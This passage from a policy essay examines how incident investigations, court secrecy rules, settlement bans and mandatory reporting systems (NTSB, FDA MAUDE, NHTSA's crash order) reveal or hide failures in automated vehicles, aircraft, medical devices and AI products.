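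The investigators also examined how Uber ran its tests. The employee at the wheel had been watching a video on her phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported, while General Motors' Cruise still used two. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan or separate safety division. The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for failing to assess the risks and supervise its drivers, which it attributed to a poor safety culture. Arizona prosecutors later charged the employee but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

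Any developer of self-driving cars could use these findings to check whether its own software discards an object's path after reclassifying it, or ignores people who cross in the middle of a block. It could also reconsider whether one bored employee is an adequate backup. The NTSB explained all this without publishing Uber's source code, so the company did not have to reveal its most valuable secrets. In the settled Tesla cases, by contrast, outsiders often still don't know whether the software detected the obstacle.

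Uber rewrote its software after the crash. According to Fortune, it told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. When Uber resumed testing on public roads, it put two employees in each car. It is much harder to establish whether other developers found the same faults in their own software.

The NTSB (2019) also asked NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA (2020) replied within 90 days but kept the assessments voluntary. It did start requiring crash reports in 2021.

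### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Less than five months later, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The same software had repeatedly pushed both planes' noses down. Aviation already had investigators, flight recorders and confidential reports, but they did not prevent the second crash.

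The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to keep the nose from rising too far. It relied on one sensor at a time, so one bad reading could trigger it over and over. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to act only in rare high-speed conditions, but later made it about four times as strong and extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had learned of this extension in 2016 and concealed it from the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group dropped MCAS from its report, and airlines' manuals did not explain it. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

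A House committee published further findings in September 2020, after collecting hundreds of thousands of pages from Boeing, the FAA and others. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training on the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down anything new. Boeing had also known since 2017 that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes, but it told the FAA and the airlines only after the first crash.

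In its first bulletin after that crash, Boeing told pilots how to respond to a false sensor reading but did not mention MCAS by name. It identified the system to airlines a few days later. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The public did not see the estimate until the House committee released it a year later, after the second crash.

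Within a month of the first crash, Indonesia's investigators had published flight recorder data showing the automatic commands to push the nose down. They also reported that a crew had survived the same fault on the same plane the night before by switching off the motor that moved the tail. That crew didn't write down everything that had happened, so neither the mechanics nor the next pilots knew the full story. American pilots sent complaints about the MAX to ASRS that autumn, and one called the plane's manual "criminally insufficient." So outsiders knew of the failure and much of its cause well before the second crash. But they didn't have the FAA's estimate of the danger, and no one with the power to ground the plane was willing to use it.

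The investigations eventually led to a better aircraft. Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. Before US flights resumed in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required simulator training. The final report on the Ethiopian crash did not come out until December 2022. The NTSB published its own comments, objecting that the report neglected the crew's performance. Ethiopia's government, which owns the airline, had also led the investigation, as Annex 13 allows.

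Most of the families' lawsuits settled on confidential terms. In November 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, who agreed not to seek punitive damages, so later trials could only decide how much Boeing would pay. The first verdict, in November 2025, awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. The jury did not have to consider who at Boeing knew about MCAS, and most of what the families' lawyers obtained in discovery has never become public.

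Another civil suit did reveal something new about Boeing's board, a level of the company that crash investigators rarely examine. Shareholders used their right to inspect corporate records to obtain board papers, then sued the directors for neglecting safety. Their complaint, drawn largely from those papers, alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about safety problems. The suit settled for $237.5 million, and the agreement was public because a judge had to approve it.

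The 737 MAX case is strong evidence that independent investigation can establish the technical cause of a crash without a lawsuit, but it is also evidence against relying on investigation alone. Congress and prosecutors, who were looking for someone to blame, exposed most of the concealment because they could compel Boeing to produce the documents.

### Applying the model to AI

Michael Chatzipanagiotis, a legal scholar, has proposed changes along these lines to the EU's AI Act. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), he would separate reporting from liability and set up independent bodies to investigate. The Act requires the company that provides a high-risk AI system to report a serious incident and then investigate it itself, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). If Calder's assistant fell under those rules, Calder would investigate its own software and decide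 how thoroughly to do so. Ansari warns that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicize them.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) would borrow from Regulation 376/2014, the EU's aviation reporting rule, which it treats as proof that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the person reporting. The paper would also replace written accounts with broad categories to protect privacy, but this would lose a lot of useful detail. Herzberg's death might appear as "pedestrian, misclassified," and nobody would learn that the software had repeatedly discarded the record of her path.

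The AI Act also leaves out near misses, which ASRS collects. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident depends mainly on harm that has already happened. The paper also found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI.

In the United States, Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed combining compulsory and voluntary reports with an independent board to investigate the worst cases. A fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy has drafted a smaller version for Utah, which exempts some AI companies from certain rules while they test products under state supervision. According to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*, those companies would pledge to publish what investigators found. Utah can offer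 the exemptions, which the companies want, in exchange for that pledge.

The AI industry has its own plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which deals mainly with security failures. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model and promises confidential reports and analysis without blame. More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia and Cisco, belong to the coalition behind SAFE, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Accascina likes the idea but notes that it has no equivalent of NASA, since the participating companies would run the exchange themselves, with governments as observers. He would keep the reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, so that developers outside the group could use them.

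The comparison with aviation has weak points. Two manufacturers build most of the world's large airliners, so a correction can reach much of the global fleet through a few regulators. There are far more AI developers, and anyone can modify a model after downloading its weights. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that AI incidents span many industries and that AI has no investigators like aviation's. A board could still investigate a few important cases, as the NTSB does with road crashes. It would probably never investigate a single overdose like Doyle's, so someone would have to notice from smaller reports that hers was the third.

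A bigger difference is that AI engineers have no license to lose. ASRS can offer pilots protection from having the FAA suspend the license they need to work. AI engineers are more likely to fear losing their jobs, and their employers fear lawsuits and bad publicity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting could ease the worry about reputation, but protection from lawsuits would come at the victims' expense. Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina on CircleID, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of security failures.

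Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, while outsiders often learn about an AI failure only when the company tells them. An AI company also holds its own logs and may delete them, as Tesla apparently did with its copy of the collision snapshot from the Key Largo crash. Airliners, by contrast, must carry recorders that survive a crash, and investigators take charge of them. This gap in evidence is probably the easiest to close, because software can record a great deal cheaply. SAFE would have its members preserve detailed records of failures, according to Axios. For Calder, that would mean keeping the exact version of the software that answered Doyle and the shortened drug record it had read.

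Airlines also have a common interest in safety, since a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. James Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, in which airlines, manufacturers and the government study shared data. AI companies may have less reason to join. A user who hears that one chatbot gave dangerous advice can switch to another the same day, so a rival may gain from the failure. That could change if the public began to distrust chatbots in general. Until then, a voluntary scheme will probably attract the more careful companies first and collect the least information about the others.

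## Whether judges limit secrecy, and whether limits stop cases from settling

AI has no independent accident investigators like those in aviation, so a lawsuit is often the only way for an outsider to see a company's files. How much the public then learns depends partly on whether judges limit secrecy and whether those limits stop cases from settling. Defenders of confidentiality say that judges already refuse unjustified secrecy, and that many companies would stop settling if they couldn't buy silence. Advocates of disclosure deny both claims. From the 1980s on, the two sides argued from little more than anecdotes, until a team led from Stanford Law School began counting cases.

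### Joint requests for protective orders

Judge Kravitz told Congress in 2008 that courts "review such motions carefully and often deny or modify them." Engstrom and colleagues tested claims like this in *Secrecy by Stipulation*, using the dockets of more than 2.2 million federal civil cases, nearly all of those filed from 2005 through 2012. A docket lists every filing and order in a case, with a line or two of text for each. These dockets had nearly 80 million entries, far too many to read.

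The researchers first pulled out every entry containing the words "protective order." Many were irrelevant, such as schedules that only gave a deadline for requesting one. So the researchers read a random sample of 2,250 entries and marked which ones recorded a request or a ruling, and whether both sides had joined in it. They then trained a computer program on this sample to label the rest. The program identified joint orders with 98 percent accuracy. Finally, the researchers searched for words such as "denied" to find the refusals.

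Judges refused only 4.1 percent of the joint requests, even though the researchers' count of refusals included partial refusals and requests that no longer mattered. In injury cases the figure was 3.6 percent. Of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 joint requests, 392 had never refused one.

Kravitz had relied on an older study of three federal districts, in which judges denied 30 to 45 percent of requests for protective orders. But most of those requests were contested. When both sides agreed, judges rejected about 1 percent, so the older study doesn't really conflict with the newer one.

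A high approval rate can have innocent explanations. Lawyers might ask the judge's staff informally what the judge will accept, and correct their draft before the judge rules. If this were common, judges should rarely refuse after lawyers file a second joint request, because it would fix whatever was wrong with the first. But the researchers found a refusal rate of 7.7 percent, higher than average, in cases with two joint requests and one ruling. They treat this as weak evidence, since cases that need two requests may be unusual in other ways.

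Approved orders show little sign that lawyers ask for secrecy only when they have a good reason, as they might if they expected judges to be strict. Of the 300 approved orders that Engstrom and colleagues read, 32 percent mentioned "good cause," the legal test, and 17 percent included a reason specific to the case. In at least 78 percent, the judge signed the lawyers' draft without changing its terms. Some judges may have given their reasons at a hearing that left no transcript, and the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits don't require reasons when both sides agree. But in the three circuits that insist on good cause, even fewer orders, 12 percent, included a specific reason.

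The team also read 100 refusals. Judges most often objected that the draft would seal court filings automatically, didn't show good cause, or covered too much. Forty-four of the refusals came from the Central District of California, where three judges wrote 23 of those. The district is in the lenient Ninth Circuit, so whether anyone checks a joint request seems to depend more on the judge than on the circuit's law. After a full refusal, 40 percent of the cases never got a protective order. Discovery can apparently go ahead without one, although some of those cases may have ended soon after the refusal.

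### Motions to seal court filings

Judges are supposed to be much stricter about sealing documents that a party has filed with the court. In *[Sealed Document]*, a 2026 draft, Engstrom and colleagues applied a similar method to more than 2 million cases filed from 2005 through 2011. They labeled 2,500 docket entries by hand, trained language models and other programs on four-fifths of them, and checked the results on the rest. The programs' labels implied that judges refused about 11 percent of requests to seal. But in more than 600 orders that the researchers read themselves, judges granted 96 percent of requests in full and refused 2.4 percent outright.

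They suspect that the programs caused most of this gap. About 15 of every 100 entries labeled as rulings on sealing were rulings on something else, and judges probably refuse other kinds of request more often. For example, if the programs labeled 200 entries as sealing rulings, about 170 would be correct and 30 would not. If judges refused 7 of the 170 sealing requests and 15 of the other 30 requests, the programs would count 22 refusals in 200, or 11 percent, when the true refusal rate for sealing requests was about 4 percent. The researchers' main figure, that judges grant at least 90 percent of sealing requests, is therefore probably too low.

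The orders again show little sign that judges weighed the requests. Just under half cited any legal standard, most often good cause, the easier test meant for protective orders. Even outside the Eleventh Circuit and discovery disputes, where the easier test may be correct, 32 percent of the orders relied on it. Only 10 percent tried to apply the law to the facts, and 3 percent contained a specific finding of fact. More than half sealed entire filings, although judges are supposed to seal no more than necessary.

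If lawyers asked for secrecy only when they had a strong case, their requests should contain the arguments that the orders lack. The team checked 40 requests that judges had granted without explanation. Of these, 58 percent cited a legal standard, but nearly always by just referring to a local court rule, and the requests generally lacked the facts that the law requires. The sample is small, but this is the most direct test of whether lawyers ask only when they have a strong case, and the results suggest that they don't.

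The evidence is good that judges often don't check requests to seal. It is much weaker evidence that the sealed documents should have been open, because a poorly written request can still have a good reason behind it, such as protecting someone's medical records. Outsiders can't read what a judge has sealed, so neither study can show how many hazards the orders hid. Reuters came closer in 2019, when it found that judges had let parties seal evidence relevant to public health or safety in about half of the 115 largest federal product liability proceedings.

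Judges don't seem to take more care when safety is at stake. In the orders the team read, they granted 98 percent of requests to seal in injury cases and 95 percent in others. The difference may be chance, but there is no sign of the stricter review that many appeals courts want in public health cases. One reason may be that judges rarely hear arguments for openness. The other side opposed only about one request in 14, and three-quarters drew no response. If Calder asked to seal the two earlier complaints about its medicine assistant, Ruth Doyle's lawyer would probably not oppose the request.

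About 12 percent of judges with at least 10 rulings on sealing requests had never refused one, though the draft gives the figure as roughly 15 percent elsewhere. Both figures are far below the 54 percent who never refused a joint protective order. The real share is probably higher, because rulings the programs mislabeled as refusals would make some judges look stricter than they were.

Both studies use dockets that end in 2014, before anyone sued over Autopilot or a chatbot, and both come from a team that wants reform. Smaller studies by other researchers help with both problems. Engstrom and colleagues describe one by Seth Endo, a law professor, who found that judges denied five of 100 joint requests for protective orders from January 2018. Chelsea Hanlock studied lawsuits filed against New York City police officers from 2014 to 2018 and found that judges fully denied fewer than 1 percent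 of joint requests. Elizabeth Rowe examined federal dockets from 2019 to 2023 and, according to Engstrom and colleagues, found that outsiders intervened to oppose sealing in fewer than 0.3 percent of the cases where someone requested it. All of these studies cover federal courts, but many of the suits against OpenAI are in a California state court.

### Why sealed settlements look rare

Kravitz had another reason to think secrecy was under control. The 2004 study by Reagan and colleagues at the Federal Judicial Center had found sealed settlements in only about one federal case in 227. A separate study by the Center in 2009 found that only 0.2 percent of federal cases were completely sealed, but it excluded any case about which the researchers could find some public information. Lawyers for Civil Justice, the business group, has cited the 2009 figure as evidence that no new rule on sealing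 is needed.

These numbers are compatible with the Stanford team's because the studies counted different things. Suppose the judge in Doyle's case signs a joint protective order and seals two exhibits, and Doyle and Calder then sign a confidential settlement, which stays in their lawyers' files.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Result | Would Doyle's case count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Judicial Center, 2004 | Settlement agreements sealed by a court | 0.4% of cases | No |
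| Federal Judicial Center, 2009 | Cases sealed completely | 0.2% of cases | No |
| *Secrecy by Stipulation* | Joint requests for protective orders | In 2.8% of cases; judges granted about 96% | Yes, for the protective order |
| *[Sealed Document]* | Sealed filings and rulings on sealing | In about 3% of cases; judges granted at least 90% of requests | Yes, for the exhibits |

None of the four would count the settlement itself, because nobody filed it with the court. Sealed agreements can therefore be rare in court files even if most settlements are confidential.

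Court secrecy is most common in the cases that get far enough to produce evidence. The Stanford figures may also look small partly because they include the third or more of federal cases that never reach discovery, where nobody needs a protective order. In cases where the defendant had at least answered the complaint, the share with a joint request rose from 5.5 percent of those filed in 2005 to 8.5 percent of those filed in 2012. Of the cases that reached summary judgment, roughly 10 percent had at least one sealed document.

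### California's ban on silence in harassment settlements

The second dispute is over whether cases still settle when the law forbids confidentiality. Mike Delikat, a defense lawyer, said there was "really no middle ground": either he would not pay or the victim would not talk. Gloria Allred, whose firm has reportedly represented thousands of people who signed nondisclosure agreements, also said defendants often refuse to settle unless the deal is confidential.

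California's Stand Together Against Non-Disclosure (STAND) Act of 2018 provides a test of these predictions. It forbids settlement terms that stop people from disclosing the facts of a claim of sexual harassment, sexual assault or sex discrimination. The ban applies once the claim has been filed with a court or government agency. In 2021 the Silenced No More Act extended the ban to discrimination and harassment based on race, religion, age, disability and some other characteristics.

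The parties may still settle and keep the amount secret. The victim's name can also stay private, but the accused person's can't, as CalMatters' *Secret Settlements (SIGNED)* explains.

In *Shedding Light on Secret Settlements*, Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2025) studied some 262,000 cases filed in the Los Angeles County Superior Court before and after the changes, according to Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project*. Since settlements are private, the researchers looked for signs that companies had stopped settling. If companies had begun to fight instead, cases should have lasted longer and produced more docket entries. If victims had given up hope of being paid, fewer of them should have sued.

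Harassment cases might have changed for other reasons, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in cases the law covered with the change in similar cases it didn't. If harassment filings fell by 6 percent and the comparison filings fell by 4 percent, for example, they would attribute only the 2-point difference to the law. The method assumes that both groups would have changed at the same rate without the law. This is uncertain here because the #MeToo movement, which led to the STAND Act, may have encouraged more people to sue over harassment just as the law took effect. Such an increase could hide some of the harm that critics predicted.

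Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a summary for policymakers, reports a modest drop in filings, a slight rise in the number of cases lasting more than 18 months, and a small drop in docket entries. A widespread refusal to settle would almost certainly have shown up in these figures.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence about settlement amounts is weaker. They interviewed nearly two dozen lawyers, and only one thought the law had weakened plaintiffs' bargaining position in about 10 percent of cases. The others said settlements had not become smaller. But payments vary so much from case to case that a lawyer could easily miss a drop of 5 or 10 percent. Some of the lawyers and plaintiffs also described the end of enforced silence as a great relief, which court records don't show.

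The drop in filings, though modest, could mean less disclosure. The 2018 ban begins only when someone files a claim, so a company that wants silence has a reason to pay before then, as Moss predicted companies would. Some victims may also have decided not to sue. The filing counts don't separate these two explanations.

Engstrom and colleagues considered several reasons why so little changed. Lawyers might be ignoring or evading the Act. It might make some victims more willing to sue and others less willing, so that its effects cancel out. Or settling might be better than a trial for both sides, even without secrecy. They favor a fourth explanation, that the Act still lets each side keep secret what it most wants to hide. Companies worry that a published amount will attract similar demands, and many victims want to keep their names private. If this explanation is right, the study supports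 a limited ban like California's but can't show what a total ban would do.

### How far the result applies to AI injuries

A company facing an injury claim has much the same choice as an employer accused of harassment. A trial is expensive and usually attracts more attention than an open settlement, so settling should still be attractive when the settlement can't be confidential.

But silence about a product can be worth much more, because one fault may injure many people. In the earlier example, four other patients had claims against Calder, and a ban on secrecy reduced Doyle's settlement from $280,000 to $240,000. With forty other patients and everything else unchanged, the ban would reduce it from $1 million to $600,000. The case would still settle, because a trial would alert even more of the forty, but the ban would cut Doyle's settlement by ten times as much. The Los Angeles study has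 no direct data on settlement amounts to show whether real plaintiffs would suffer such a loss.

The STAND Act also mostly frees people to describe what happened to them. Doyle could do the same under a similar law, but the details of how Calder's software confused two drugs would be in the company's documents. Calder might resist much harder if a rule required it to disclose those documents, since they could help its rivals as well as other patients. It could also use its arbitration clause to take the dispute out of court.

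The Key Largo crash case shows that refusing confidentiality can lead to a trial, but the victims and Tesla may have been too far apart on money to settle anyway, so the case is weak evidence of how often refusals would lead to trials. The Los Angeles results make it unlikely that a limited ban would stop most injury cases from settling. They are much weaker evidence of how much money plaintiffs would lose, or of what would happen under a rule that opened a company's internal files.

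Roughly a dozen states, beginning with Florida, have restricted court secrecy that hides public dangers. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing product cases in those states, before and after the change, with cases in neighboring states. They could also compare the effects of newer state laws on harassment settlements. New York allows confidentiality if the person complaining prefers it, while New Jersey and Nevada make such terms unenforceable, according to Stanford Law School. If payments fell only in the stricter states, that would support the critics' argument.

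Settlement amounts will be harder to get. Liability insurers pay many injury settlements, including those reached before anyone sues. A state could require insurers to report each payment confidentially and say whether the settlement required silence. To find out how often sealing hides a hazard, a court could appoint a neutral expert to read a random sample of sealed filings from product cases and publish only how many hid a hazard.

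## Whether mandatory reports supply what settlements withhold

Miller's preference for regulators over courts would be easier to accept if companies had to report every serious failure and the regulator published the reports, because secrecy in court would then matter much less. Two American industries that use AI already have mandatory reporting. Medical device makers have had to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984. Companies that make or operate automated vehicles have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA since 2021.

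### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, killing at least three. It treated patients with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. On an earlier model, mechanical locks kept the strong beam from firing unless the target was in place. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software to do this.

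The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, felt a burning heat during treatment. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have misfired, and AECL said it could not. The patient sued that autumn, but the FDA apparently didn't hear of her injury until the following year. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, later wrote to AECL about a patient with striped burns. AECL replied in February 1986 that the machine could not have caused them and that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage." By then it knew about the Georgia lawsuit and about an overdose in Ontario. A month later a man in Tyler, Texas, received a fatal dose, and AECL's engineers also told that hospital that they knew of no such accidents.

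After a second overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out with the machine's operator how to reproduce the fault. If the operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss the correction and fire the strong beam with no target in the way. AECL then reported the problem to the FDA, which declared the machine defective in May 1986. The sixth overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, came from a different software fault.

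The patients and families who sued over Therac-25 overdoses settled out of court, so no trial examined the machine's software. Those settlements probably didn't cause the later overdoses, because most of the patients were hurt before a lawsuit could have run its course. Assurances from AECL, the manufacturer, did more harm because they left each hospital thinking it was the first to have an accident. The lawsuits eventually proved useful. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner drew on depositions from them, along with FDA memos and letters, to write the 1993 paper *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, which software engineers still study.

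At the time, US law required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Congress's auditors found that the FDA was learning of fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990.

### Who has to report a device failure

The current rules are in Part 803 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

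| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | Deaths | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or the FDA if they don't know who made the device | 10 working days |
| Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
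| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries | The FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| | Malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 days |

Doctors in private offices and patients may report a problem but don't have to. For those required to report, the duty begins when they have information that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to the harm. A lawsuit can supply that information, so a manufacturer has to report an injury it learns about from a plaintiff's lawyer, even if it settles the case. It must also investigate the event and try to find the cause. In principle, then, reports under Part 803 supply what a confidential settlement withholds.

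The FDA removes patients' names and trade secrets from these reports and publishes most of them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Anyone can search it by product and read a short description of what happened, often followed by the manufacturer's conclusion. If the physicists in Yakima and Tyler had read such an entry about the Therac-25 in Georgia, they would at least have known that AECL's assurances were wrong.

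MAUDE has well-known failings. Many device problems never reach it, because a nurse may blame a colleague instead of the device, or a manufacturer may decide that the device played no part. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, but nobody knows how many it should receive. The reports also can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts how often doctors use each device.

Some reports also come late. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than four million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022 for the *BMJ*. About 71 percent arrived within the 30 days allowed, and 9 percent arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the problem. Many of the rest had missing or impossible dates.

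The FDA itself caused the worst failing. For two decades it let some manufacturers send it periodic summaries of familiar problems, which it kept out of its public database, MAUDE. In 2019 Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed how much this "alternative summary reporting" had hidden. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions went into the FDA's private files. A surgeon who checked MAUDE would have thought that the staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released records of more than five million incidents. It later tightened its rules for staplers, although it had already held most of those stapler reports for years. This suggests that public access to the reports mattered as much as the duty to file them.

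### AI devices in the FDA's database

Boris Babic and colleagues examined MAUDE's reports on AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025). They linked 823 devices that use AI to 943 reports filed from 2010 through 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and most of the others had none. Some of those devices may be very safe, and doctors may catch many errors before they hurt anyone. But Babic and colleagues concluded that the system is inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices.

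A main objection to MAUDE is that it is set up for devices that break. An AI system may instead get gradually worse because a hospital's patients differ from the people whose data trained it, or because doctors start using a new scanner. No single event marks the change. If software overlooks a tumor, the patient may not find out for a year, and by then nobody may suspect the software.

Reports about AI devices often contain too little detail to show whether AI contributed to the problem. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 of them for a 2024 article in *npj Digital Medicine*. They judged that AI might have contributed in about a quarter, and in another third they couldn't tell. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, from August 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of some 950 AI devices. About 43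 percent of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's authorization. If so many faults appear that early, a report six months late misses much of the period when it would be most useful.

Reuters showed in February 2026 how much a reporter can learn from MAUDE and the limits of what it contains. Its reporting covered the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In about the first three years of the device's use, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. After the manufacturer, Acclarent, added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other problems, and at least 10 people were injured. Many of the reports alleged that the system gave surgeons wrong information about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery,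 and both sued.

The company that now owns Acclarent replied that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. More frequent use of the device after 2021 may explain some of the alarming increase in reports, but MAUDE has no count of operations to check this against. MAUDE also lacks the results of Acclarent's tests from before and after the AI was added, which would come close to showing whether the AI was responsible. The patients' lawyers can demand those results in discovery. If the two cases settle confidentially, the public will still have the reports but probably not the test results.

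### The Standing General Order

NHTSA used to learn of crashes involving automated vehicles haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that chose to report them. In 2021 it issued the Standing General Order (SGO), which requires named companies to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the order covers both automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving, while a Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or FSD, still needs a human driver to watch the road.

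A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and either someone died or went to a hospital, an airbag inflated, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable person. For automated driving systems, it must also report crashes where a vehicle had to be towed, and many that only damaged property.

NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, some of which they once had to report within a day. They report lesser crashes of automated driving systems monthly, and no longer have to report some minor ones. In May 2026 the agency decided to keep this version while it works on turning the order into a permanent regulation, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It rejected requests to add near misses, to require independent checks of the reports, and to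 collect each company's mileage. Aviation's confidential reporting system collects reports of near misses, but NHTSA thought requiring them would burden companies too much.

Like Part 803, the order can require companies to report information that a settlement keeps confidential. The reporting deadline runs from when a company has "notice" of a crash from any source, and the definition of notice specifically includes claims, demands and lawsuits. The company must report the allegation even if it thinks the allegation is false. If a driver's lawyer sends a carmaker a claim over a crash and they settle a week later without a lawsuit, the carmaker must still report to NHTSA.

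Mandatory reporting works less well for a company that collects little data. Consumer Reports (2026) described two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford's cars sent the company data for evaluating the system, but Ford hadn't set them up to send crash data. It learned of one death from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators called after a month. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their cars to be required to find and report crashes. Otherwise a carmaker can keep its number of reported crashes low by not looking for them.

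The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' main trade group, asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports because half of new cars now offer Level 2 systems and companies have to review every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. It also complained that the figures lack context. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. In July, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reported that the agency's follow-up with companies since June 2025 had helped open seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. A recall normally comes with a public description of the defect, which most settled lawsuits do not produce.

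### What Tesla blacks out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, but a company may ask it to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and a short narrative of what happened. An engineer at another company would read these fields first. NHTSA keeps them confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request, and it says it can't show them even to state governments.

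Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports, and the other two fields in virtually all of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Tesla matters more than the others because, by Electrek's count, it files about 85 percent of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 so far. That share is a poor measure of safety because, as Electrek concedes, Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's, and its cars are unusually good at reporting crashes to the company.

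Electrek campaigns against the redactions, so its numbers need checking. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 135 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in March 2026, 209 in June and a record 236 in July. NHTSA hasn't published a matching count for Tesla, but it received reports of 787 driver-assistance crashes from all companies between mid-June and the end of 2025, or about 120 a month. If Tesla accounted for 85 percent of those, it had about 100 a month, and its count would have had to more than double to reach Lambert's July figure.

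Electrek's monthly totals are plausible, though they don't measure how dangerous the software is. NHTSA expects 3,704 driver-assistance reports a year, about 309 a month, and said in May that this was consistent with what it had been receiving. If Tesla's 236 reports were 85 percent of a monthly total, that total would be about 278. But NHTSA's other figure, 787 reports in six and a half months, comes to only about 1,450 a year. Part of the difference may come from growth in 2026, and part from counting reports instead of crashes, because one crash can produce several reports.

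Electrek's work on individual deaths is more useful. Tesla's reports still show the city, month, time, vehicle and speed, and Electrek compares these details with local news and police statements. In May 2026 a 23-year-old man died in Clute, Texas, when his Model 3 left the road and crashed into an empty public pool. Police suspected a medical episode. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* matched the death to a report in which Tesla recorded a speed of 104 miles an hour and marked the driver-assistance system as "verified engaged." The police may still be right, because the man could have lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator. The report's narrative might settle the question, but Tesla withheld it.

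In Moraine, Ohio, news reports of a motorcyclist's death mentioned only "a sedan," but Tesla's report identified a Model X with driver assistance on. Lambert added four fatal crashes from July, including one in Maryland that killed three people when a Tesla turned left in front of a motorcycle. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches in November. These matches don't establish that the software was at fault, but without the reports, families and local police might never have known to ask whether it was.

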